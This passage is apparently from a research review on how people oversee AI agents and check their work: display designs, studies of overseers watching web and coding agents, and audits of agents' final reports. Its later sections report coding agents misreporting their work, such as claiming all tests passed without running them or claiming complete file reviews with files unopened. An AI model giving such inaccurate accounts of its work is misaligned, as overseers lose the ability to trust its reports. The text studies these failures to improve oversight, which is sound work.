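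The errors were probably easier to find in the later study, by Lim and colleagues, than in the earlier one, by Zhou and colleagues. People reading plain reasoning located 95.5% of them in the later study and 66.1% in the earlier one. Lim and colleagues used two kinds of error, both of which appear in a particular step, while Zhou and colleagues used nine, including missing steps and mistakes in converting units. The solutions in the earlier study had four to seven steps, while the responses in the later one averaged about four. Lim and colleagues' participants also read six responses to the same question, so they could compare them. Cognitive load theory predicts little benefit from a better layout when the material is this easy.

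The measures differed as well. If structured formats make people more likely to reject a response, people using them would score well when nine in ten solutions are wrong but raise false alarms when many are correct. This could explain part of the disagreement, but not why people located errors better with interactive formats.

### Formats that people like

People's ratings and their performance differed more clearly in an experiment on reasoning written for the user. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) used cognitive load theory to design steps that a reader could check one at a time. Each step stated its goal, premises and result, so the reader didn't have to remember earlier parts of the solution. Clicking on a step highlighted the steps it depended on.

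Eighty people judged four solutions to mathematics problems, two of them wrong, presented either in this format or as plain reasoning. Those with the new format rated it easier to use (6.1 against 5.7 out of 7) and more useful (5.8 against 5.4). But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for plain reasoning, a difference that was not significant. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format recognised at least one wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 with plain reasoning, a difference just short of significance on a simple test (p ≈ .06).

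The model's output was about three times as long in the new format, partly because of hidden formatting marks and partly because each step repeated its context. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the structure's benefit. This would resemble the redundancy effect, but the experiment did not measure cognitive load.

Long chains of reasoning are hard to check because they can have a hundred steps, with false starts and corrections. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a display called ReasonDiag that draws each step as a circle, connects it to the steps it depends on, and marks suspected errors in red. One mathematics student started from the answer to a 97-step calculation and followed the red lines back to a subtraction in which the model had not reduced the thousands digit after borrowing from it.

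Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps. They had no other display to compare it with, and the researchers did not report how many errors the participants found. Some struggled when one step had lines to many others, and one said it became impossible to tell which circles were connected. In a separate test, the automatic marks caught about 80% of the wrong steps, but only about 31% of the marked steps were wrong.

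### How well the first prediction holds up

The table separates changes in arrangement from changes in content. It includes Irons and colleagues' comparison of a full article with the three paragraphs that best matched an answer.

| Study | Change in arrangement | Change in content | Time | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Matching colours | None in the wording | 24% less | Fewer wrong responses rejected |
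| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | Links from numbers to table cells | None in the wording | 20% less | No difference found |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | Links from phrases to passages | A missing link could hint at an error | 38% less on summaries with errors | Many more correct answers about those summaries |
| Zhou and colleagues | Two panels, colours and separate steps | Added summary; code or a graph in two formats | 7% to 11% less, not significant | More wrong steps located |
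| Irons and colleagues | Relevant paragraphs picked out | Much less text | 28% less | Similar d′ |
| Lim and colleagues | Different divisions of the reasoning | Different wording, length and detail | Not compared | Plain reasoning best, on few judgements |
| Schröppel | Separate, linked steps | Much longer text | Not compared | No significant difference |

None of these experiments changed only the distance between a source and a claim. The first two come closest to a fair test because they kept the wording constant, but they varied how easily readers could match two pieces of text, not how far apart the pieces were. Zhou and colleagues did change the position of the problem, but they changed much else at the same time.

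There is moderately good evidence that links and highlights save time, since all three experiments that added them found savings of a fifth or more. They did not consistently raise d′. Participants detected errors better in one experiment, equally well in another and less well in the third, where participants may have traded accuracy for speed.

The prediction that layout matters most for complex checks remains untested, because none of the experiments on links varied how many interacting elements a check involved. A test could use expense claims and show the receipts either beside the matching lines or in another window. Half the claims would be correct, and the errors in the rest would include wrong taxi fares and meals that together exceed the daily limit. If the closer layout raised d′ for the meal errors but not for the fare errors, the split-attention effect would apply to raters much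 as it does to students.

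## Experiments in which people watch or replay an AI's actions

A rater who reads an agent's note about an expense claim learns only what the agent put in the note. A recording can also show that the agent skipped a step, such as opening the page with the daily limit. But the rater has to notice the missing step among many routine ones, and may have to read the agent's reasons at the same time.

### A web agent on video beside its written plan

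In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people to oversee an agent on websites with manipulative designs, often called dark patterns. Each of the 16 sites had one such design, such as a pre-ticked box allowing data sharing, an item in the shopping cart that the user hadn't chosen, or a false deadline. Each person did eight tasks alone, such as buying a product or posting a comment, and oversaw OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on the other eight.

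The overseers watched a pre-recorded video of Operator's actions beside a text panel showing its plan. They could pause the video, let it play to show they approved of the agent's actions, or skip it to show they disagreed. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about manipulation.

Eight people described switching between the two panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Some overseers relied on the plan alone. Thirteen people said they had to guess the agent's intent, because the display showed what it was doing but not why. One wondered why the agent had bought a particular product and assumed the product was the cheapest. This looks like split attention, made worse by a lack of words explaining the agent's actions. But the evidence comes from interviews, and nobody used a different display, so we can't tell how much of the trouble the two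 panels caused.

Watching also narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the item the agent had selected. One accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then revisited the website and realised that the bags might be too small. People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone.

### The agent's skill and the overseer's

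People still avoided the manipulation more often when they oversaw the agent, with the average rising from 72% to 85%. In the paper's results table, avoidance rose in ten of the 16 tasks, stayed the same in four and fell in two. The paper's text gives the number of improvements as 14, which includes the four ties. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the two falls could be due to one or two people.

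Much of the improvement may be due to Operator. Tang and colleagues chose it because it had done best of the six agents they tested without overseers, avoiding 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopping to ask the user for confirmation in the other five tasks. Dividing the results this way gives the following averages.

| What Operator did in the earlier test | People working alone | People overseeing Operator |
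|---|---|---|
| Avoided the manipulation (11 tasks) | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask (5 tasks) | 33% | 54% |

If the videos showed the same behaviour as the earlier test, an overseer who approved everything in the first 11 tasks would have scored 100%. The rise from 90% to 98% therefore doesn't show how well people check an agent. In the other five tasks, the overseers had a decision to make and did better than people working alone, but Operator's request for confirmation had already drawn their attention to the risky step.

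Overseers also tended to end a task when the agent did something unexpected, which let them avoid some manipulations without recognising them. Every site contained a trick, so stopping never counted as a false alarm. Testing overseers' skill would require recordings in which the agent falls for a trick and others in which it does nothing wrong.

An omission may be easier to see in a recording than in written reasoning, at least for someone who knows what the agent ought to open. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, some people intervened when they saw the agent skip the terms and conditions without scrolling through them, but the paper doesn't report how many noticed. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, only 39% of readers reported an error when written reasoning lacked a necessary step.

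Tang and colleagues suggest replacing the two panels with a single display that marks on the live page what the agent read, which options it considered and which warning signs it found. They proposed this in response to problems people described in their experiment, which reproduced the two-panel view that existing agents use. They did not test the single display. *ReUseIt* (2025) also recommends linking a web agent's messages to its actions on the page so that users can verify them.

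### Errors in a full record of text and screenshots

Screenshots avoid some of the problems of video because they stay available. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft Research, each with 12 participants who worked for a large technology company. One panel of the agent's display lists its plan, actions and summaries. The other shows the browser live and keeps screenshots, and clicking on an action brings up the matching screenshot.

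In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the agent: adding a pizza to an online cart, listing a website's tuna appetiser recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Even with a person overseeing the agent, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the recipe list and ten of twelve at the aquarium calculation.

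The one wrong pizza order shows that people can miss an error in plain view. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Comparing three with two takes almost no working memory, so a simpler layout might not have helped someone who saw no reason to check.

The aquarium errors were harder to catch. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them found the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. The agent had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

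Nine of the twelve people complained that the record was long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps, though the screenshots should have made such luck unnecessary. Some doubted what the agent was doing but chose not to check. People also disagreed about what counted as an error. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was probably good enough.

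### Summaries of what the agent did

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand, each linked to annotated screenshots. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation summary was a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the evidence. The specification was a checklist of the task's requirements, followed by the assumptions the agent made. People could still open the full record.

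With each summary, people judged two wrong answers and one correct one. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages, and d′ includes the usual correction for small samples.

| Summary | Wrong answers detected | Correct answers accepted | d′ | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 0.9 | 391 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 0.9 | 390 |
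| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 2.1 | 525 |

These figures can't show that the specification is better, because each summary came with different tasks. With only two wrong answers per summary, one easy error would put the specification ahead. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as correct. Even on matched tasks, the gap between 9 and 15 detections could be due to chance.

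People who accepted wrong answers most often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart that goes from the aquarium's website to its prices to the total looks just as sensible when the agent has used the wrong price. An outline of actions can therefore reassure people much as a fluent explanation does.

The specification drew attention to assumptions and to information the agent had failed to find, which a list of completed steps leaves out. It may also have worked by prompting people to recheck the evidence. People consulted the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary, and they took the longest to decide with the specification.

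### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

In the third study, a balanced comparison, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist, highlights and links to the ordinary record. They then had 12 new people judge four answers with this design and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong. The counts are again calculated from the paper's averages.

| | Ordinary record | New design |
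|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Seconds taken when people detected an error | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence after detecting an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People caught no more errors with the new design than with the ordinary record. The new design's small advantage in overall accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People detected errors about 15% faster with it, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations, but because so few people took part, the margin of error runs from 1.54 standard deviations faster to 0.12 slower.

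The change in confidence may matter more. With the ordinary record, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, so a manager could have sent the doubtful cases to a second rater. With the new design, people were as confident about the errors they missed as about correct answers. Confidence after missed errors rose by a large amount, 0.85 standard deviations, but the margin of error extends almost to zero.

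The researchers suspect that the green ticks on the checklist contributed. The checklist showed a tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's own record listed it as complete, even if it wasn't. A similar checklist for the expense claim would show a tick beside "all rules checked" based only on the agent's record. Another possible reason for the lack of a difference in accuracy is that participants could use the web freely and many did the task again themselves. Raters with hundreds of answers to check would be unlikely to do that.

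### Finding the steps that matter

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that the agents took about 12 steps on average, but only about three contained evidence for the answer. The rest were steps such as loading home pages, scrolling and failed attempts. A rater who watched a whole run would spend most of the time on steps that don't help them check the answer.

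Their system, HANSEL, reopens the pages the agent relied on, with the same search terms and filters, and highlights the evidence. In one example, an agent looks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. If the agent searched in the wrong place, the user can see this on the reopened page and correct the search there. This comes close to the single display that Tang and colleagues wanted, because the evidence appears on the page where the agent found it.

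In a test with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the time and effort tasks took. But this comparison included only tasks that people completed correctly, so it doesn't measure whether they missed fewer errors. HANSEL also found only about 86% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, and a missing page could be the one with the mistake. With the expense claim, HANSEL could not reopen the page with the daily limit because the agent never visited it. A rater would have to notice that none of the selected pages mentioned a limit.

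Better organisation also helped people find facts in the records of long runs. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight people answer questions about an agent's work on two research tasks. They used an existing dashboard for one task and AgentGUI for the other. AgentGUI separates the agent's reasoning from its actions and has a timeline, but both displays covered the same kinds of information. People took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one score of 50% lowered the dashboard's average.

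The questions were about facts such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. A rater needs to be able to look these up, but that isn't enough to check the agent's work. Someone can correctly report that an agent spent ten minutes training a model without realising that it used the wrong data.

### Judging an agent from clips

People sometimes want to know how an agent behaves in general before they trust it with a particular task. Watching it in thousands of situations would take too long, so some systems summarise its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) with a selection of short clips. HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018) selects the moments it scores as most important. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) instead lets viewers request clips through menus, for example of a car that starts in the top lane and ends in the bottom one.

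The researchers compared the two methods in a study of 13 graduate students, who had to work out what made a simulated car malfunction. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane with another car below it on the screen, then tried to hit other cars. The students watched two videos of this, guessed the trigger, and tested their guesses with more clips. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 3.

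| | Clips on request (8 students) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first guesses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Exact trigger in final answer | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Average number of clips watched while testing guesses | 30 | 47 |

The students with HIGHLIGHTS made better first guesses but gave worse final answers. Three of the five rejected the right trigger in favour of a more general one. To test a guess, they needed footage that could prove it wrong, such as clips of the car in the second lane with no car below it. They had no way to ask for this, and one said seeing a hundred more videos of the same behaviour wouldn't help. The result is plausible, but the groups were far too small to confirm it. Neither group was given an explanation in words, and everyone knew the car had a fault.

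A larger experiment shows that people can watch a failure without understanding it. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, showed 70 people videos of a simulated robot that failed to make coffee because something in its surroundings had changed. Everyone also saw four stills from each video and chose the cause from 16 possible combinations of an object and a change. With only the video and stills, people were right 27% of the time.

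Next to each still, the other group also saw a generated picture of what the robot had expected its surroundings to look like. This group was right 65% of the time, a large gain, while taking no longer and reporting a lower workload. The cause was probably the extra information, since the new pictures could show an object that was missing from the stills. For the expense claim, the equivalent might be a list of the pages an agent should open for any meal claim, next to the pages it did open.

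### Teaching with words and with demonstrations

The most direct comparison of words with demonstrated actions comes from research on teaching. In *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people played a game in which a learner collected coloured shapes. Some shapes added points and others subtracted them, but only the teacher could see which. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner messages or replayed the round while the learner watched.

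In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, messages taught learners the rule better than demonstrations did, and the advantage was larger for more complex rules. A teacher could write that filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes were good. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the real one. If a teacher picks up a pink circle, the learner can't tell whether the colour, the shape or the combination matters. The people who wondered why Operator had bought a particular product had the same problem.

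In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects were good but not their colours or shapes, so their messages could only point to particular objects, such as the top two on the left. Learners did much worse with these messages, but demonstrations worked about as well as before. In *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), which used an earlier version of the game, learners with such teachers averaged 59 points from messages and 105 from demonstrations. People with no teacher also averaged 59.

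Demonstrations can thus convey something the demonstrator can't describe. The expense agent couldn't mention a limit it had overlooked, but a rater who knows the rule might see from a recording that the agent never looked it up. This is only an analogy to the game, because the teachers there always knew which objects were good.

That knowledge is also the main difference between teaching and checking. A learner can safely believe the teacher, while a rater can't take an agent's word. The learner also needs to learn a rule, whereas a rater usually has it already, as a company policy or a user's instructions, and needs to find out whether the agent followed it. The advantage of words for explaining complex rules may therefore not help the rater much.

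Teachers can also choose actions that make a task easier to understand. In an experiment described in *Showing versus Doing*, people showing a task visited a greater variety of coloured tiles than people simply doing it, and they returned to earlier positions more often, an average of 1.38 times compared with 0.10. An agent that is simply working doesn't choose its actions to help a viewer. The difference between teaching and working may not always matter, though, because about 75% of the demonstrations in the 2023 experiments by Sumers and colleagues just earned the highest possible score, as good play would.

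#### Learning from wrong actions

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people how two simulated robots chose their routes, for example when a taxi would drive through mud to save time. After watching demonstrations, one group practised by predicting the robot's route, and a second group also explained their reasoning. A third group saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and corrected it, which might seem closer to a rater's work. Everyone then took a test, and 30 people returned for another one a day or so later.

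The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. Both groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the others got slightly worse. These differences could easily be due to chance, and five of the 13 people who had explained their predictions did not return, but Narayan concludes that the new methods improve retention. The groups did not differ significantly in how taxing they found the learning, even though two of them had more to do.

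Even a clear benefit would not have shown that seeing mistakes trains people to check. The people who saw a wrong route knew it was wrong, so they never had to detect an error. The tests also measured how well people predicted the robot, and someone who has learned to predict a faulty agent perfectly will expect its faults and may stop seeing them as errors.

### Pausing, searching and comparing

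The sixth prediction was that showing actions helps only if the rater can pause, search and compare. No experiment has tested this properly. Doing so would require comparing how well three groups tell wrong outputs from correct ones: one that watches an agent without interruption, one that controls the playback and one that sees no actions. Everyone who oversaw Operator could pause, and everyone who used Magentic-UI had screenshots, so neither experiment had all three groups.

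The indirect evidence favours the prediction. People missed actions in a fast-moving video, and the students who could request clips improved their guesses. People also looked things up faster with AgentGUI and HANSEL, which suggests that search saves time. However, one person noticed the agent's assumption about the aquarium by watching at the right moment, so uninterrupted viewing can sometimes reveal an error.

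The evidence is clearer that these controls are not enough. In the third Magentic-UI study, people could pause, search and compare text with screenshots, but they still missed 11 of 24 errors with either display. In the coffee experiment, people with a video and stills knew that something had gone wrong but usually failed to identify the cause. A picture of what the robot had expected helped them. Controls may be of little use to a rater who has nothing reliable to compare the actions with.

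### Words and actions in the same experiment

None of these studies varied words and demonstrated actions independently while people checked an AI's work. The table shows what each comparison changed.

| Study | Actions shown | Words shown | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Video in every oversight task | Plan in every oversight task | Working alone or overseeing |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Screenshots in both displays | Full text in both displays | Checklist, highlights and links |
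| Zhao and colleagues | Record of actions in both displays | Record of reasoning in both displays | Organisation of the record |
| Amitai and colleagues | Clips in both conditions | No explanation in either condition | Who selected the clips |
| Singh and colleagues | Video and stills in both conditions | Same in both conditions | Pictures of what the robot expected |
| Sumers and colleagues, 2023 | Demonstrations for some pairs | Messages for the other pairs | Words or actions, never both |

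The experiments in Overcooked and Minecraft come a little closer, because they varied the words while people watched or played alongside an AI. But people could always see the AI's actions, and neither experiment had them judge whether those actions were correct. The experiments on written explanations varied the words without showing any actions.

A complete test would use four displays: the expense form and receipts alone, with a note, with a recording, and with both. Suppose d′ is 1.0 with the form and receipts alone, 1.2 with the note added, and 1.5 with the recording added instead. If the benefits of the note and recording add up, d′ should be about 1.7 with both. A value below 1.5 would mean that the note helps by itself but makes checking worse when added to a recording, perhaps because people read when they should be watching. Comparing the note alone with the recording alone could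 not reveal this, and products like Operator and Magentic-UI give their users both.

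## How overseers behave, and whether an agent's account matches its actions

A note or recording helps a rater only if the rater examines it. In most of the display experiments, people knew their job was to find errors. Someone who hands a task to an agent mainly wants it done, and has to decide how closely to check the result.

### Flaws that pass the automatic checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed the automatic checks that participants had to run before finishing. In the remaining two, the code passed those checks but violated a requirement, which the researchers called a silent defect. They had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

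People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They readily noticed the visible failures, but this took little skill because a comment beside each failed check described the problem. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, people rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

The table shows how far people got in the 71 attempts.

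| Step | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without a task-specific check. The largest drop is from checking anything at all to checking something relevant, since many people reran an example they already had or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should be zero. Such a test takes very little working memory, but someone has to think of it, just as the expense rater has to think of the daily limit.

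The overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. People fixed the refund defect in 75% of attempts and the hardest one in 8%. Programming knowledge also seemed to matter, since the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

After three tasks, everyone saw how well their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the remaining tasks, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of the checks were relevant. Because everyone received this feedback, the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice.

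A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so this is weak evidence. But if one success is enough to make people relax, raters who see long runs of good work are likely to do worse than these participants, who met flawed code in four of six tasks.

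### What eye movements can show about load

The participants wore eye-tracking glasses. On tasks where they fixed the silent defect, their eyes came to rest on a new spot about 147 times a minute, compared with 167 times when they did not. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, however, the rate was about seven a minute higher on the task where they succeeded. The overall difference may therefore reflect which people tend to fix defects, rather than slower, more careful reading when someone checks code well.

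Gaze can show where people look and how often they switch between two places, as it did in the experiment with pictures of a clock, but not what they are comparing or whether a long look at a line of code means hard thinking or daydreaming. To learn how load affects gaze, researchers would also have to vary the load, for example by putting the same defect in simple and complicated code. Dissanayake and colleagues varied only whether a defect was present and visible.

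Time on task better distinguished fixed defects from missed ones. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. But some of the extra minutes may have gone to repairing the code after they found the defect. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not differ between fixed and missed defects.

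### Waiting for an agent to finish

Many overseers look away from the agent while it works. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, almost all of whom used agents several times a day. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven picked up their phones or opened social media. Ten also said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like wasted time, and most found the agent's record hard to follow.

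Some people plan to check only at the end. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give agents permission to act, 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished. A live view would be of little use to them, though a recording might help.

The interviews record what people remembered about recent waits. They can't show how many errors got through while someone was away, or whether staying would have helped. Leaving may also be sensible when a task is easy to undo.

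#### Showing the agent's unasked decisions

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. While the agent works, a second AI model reads its output and lists decisions the user never specified, such as the formula for how many dishes a shared dinner needs. The panel also suggests ideas and answers questions about the run. Sixteen people made short videos or web applications, doing one task with Sidecar and one without it.

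| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Attention felt fragmented (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

A designer who aimed only for low mental demand would have left Sidecar out. People found the wait less taxing without it, partly because they were answering messages or shopping. Some of the extra demand with Sidecar was useful thought about the task, but some came from working out how its suggestions related to what the agent was doing, which is closer to extraneous load.

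Six people said Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions before the agent had finished. One realised that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted, and intervened. But people's ratings of how well they noticed choices they hadn't asked for did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = .242). The researchers planted no errors, so they couldn't measure what share of errors people caught. Because Sidecar combined the list of decisions with a chat and suggestions, the experiment can't show which part kept people on the page.

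Which decisions are worth listing also depends on the reader. A designer without a coding background saw decisions about an algorithm, which she had been happy to leave to the agent, but she wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the font. Many participants paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code. The panel is itself an AI's account of the work, so they may be even less likely to notice a decision it leaves out.

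### Oversight as a weekly duty

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant and write feedback on the assistant's behaviour.

The tutors found the mental demands manageable overall, but all eight described the work as repetitive by the end. One called it boring, and another eventually didn't want to read any more. They also couldn't tell whether their feedback made a difference, and one said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The lecturer had decided to test the feedback's quality first, so the researchers used it only once, in the ninth week, to revise the assistant's instructions.

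Tutors also had trouble deciding what counted as an error. One realised they had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. In signal detection terms, the tutor's threshold for objecting had moved. Several tutors asked for an agreed standard, which might fix this problem, whereas a clearer screen would not.

In the ninth week, the researchers also added features to the review software. Tutors particularly liked a filter that let them choose conversations by characteristics such as length. It made the work more varied, but if every tutor avoids the dull conversations, errors in those may go unnoticed. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors the tutors caught and had no comparison group, so the study can't show whether boredom made the tutors worse at checking.

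These studies suggest that attention may lapse before working memory is full. Programmers ran easy but irrelevant checks, agent users let their attention drift during waits of about a minute, and tutors lost interest in work they could manage. But none of the studies measured how much people were holding in mind, and load may still play an indirect part. Irons and colleagues suggested that people may avoid a careful check because they expect it to be hard.

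### Final reports compared with the record

A lapse of attention would matter less if people could rely on the agent's final report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with logs of what the agents did. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects.

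A typical session had 59 actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and a final report with four claims. On average, the claims referred to 9.4% of the actions. The researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it which types of action the agent had taken. Its reconstructions scored an average of 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the median was 0.14. The scores are low mostly because the reports are short. A correct list of four actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59. The low scores therefore don't show that the reports misled anyone.

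The comparison with the agents' plans raises a different concern. In the 2,646 sessions with a recognisable plan, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether reports then describe the plan instead of the work. They reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of six action types and calculated:

repair index = share of the report's sequence found in the plan − share found in the log

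The index is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the work. It was positive in 39% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three, and it rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). The researchers conclude that reports drift back towards abandoned plans.

Part of this relationship follows from how the index works. The index can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, because a log that contains every planned step in order also contains anything the report shares with the plan. Some rise would therefore appear even if agents had no tendency to describe what they had planned. Repeating the calculation with reports from unrelated sessions would show how much of the rise this explains.

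Neither measure shows how often reports are false. To estimate that, the researchers had a language model compare claims with the log, and it found no support for 35.3% of them. But when a person coded 99 of the claims, the model's labels matched the person's on only 56%. The model labeled 67% as supported, and the person labeled 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the 35.3% figure. In one of their examples of an unsupported claim, an agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them.

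#### How often reports contain a false or unsupported claim

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate from the same collection. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. The 37% is a share of reports, so it can't be compared with the 35.3% above, which is a share of claims.

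The researchers also categorized 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some claims fit more than one category.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | An agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of a project |
| Misreported observation | 13% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
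| Faulty technical explanation | 12% | An agent blamed one component for an audio fault without isolating the cause |
| Evidence from the wrong source | 8% | An agent declared a new version healthy after a check of the old one |

These shares cover only the misreports that users caught, and others may be harder to notice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, has the same limitation, because it counted a problem only when a developer objected or corrected the agent. If developers are as confident in flawed code as the programmers in the laboratory were, these counts will be too low.

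In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test that recorded which files each agent opened. Agents running on 12 models reviewed collections of files, for example to find security problems in billing software. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of these incomplete runs, it claimed to have read everything, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap.

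Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 2% when they had not, so the false claim itself didn't cause the misses. But a user who believed the claim would have had no reason to look for the missed defects. The rates are probably higher than they would be for simpler work, because the researchers designed the tasks to require long and thorough reviews.

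None of these comparisons can show why agents misreport their work. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that sound complete, but they did not test this.

### Readable reasoning and what drove the answer

Agents also produce reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. It can be easy to read without being faithful, though it may seem more trustworthy than a summary written afterwards.

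Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the wording of a step reveals how much it mattered. They took a model's solution to a mathematics problem, cut it off before a given step, and had the model finish it up to 50 times. They then did the same with the step included. The importance of the step is the change in how often the model reaches its original answer:

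importance = probability with the step − probability without it

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly. This did not change the probability. Later it wrote, in much the same tone, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step raised the probability from about 52% to 94% because it uncovered a wrong sign.

Other language models then tried to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed. Training a model for this task helped a lot on solutions with wrong final answers, but much less on those with correct ones.

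A step that is unimportant in this sense may be true and useful, since the model might have written an equivalent one if the researchers had removed it. The experiment also used fairly small models and had no human readers. It is still a reason to be cautious about asking raters to focus on the steps that look decisive.

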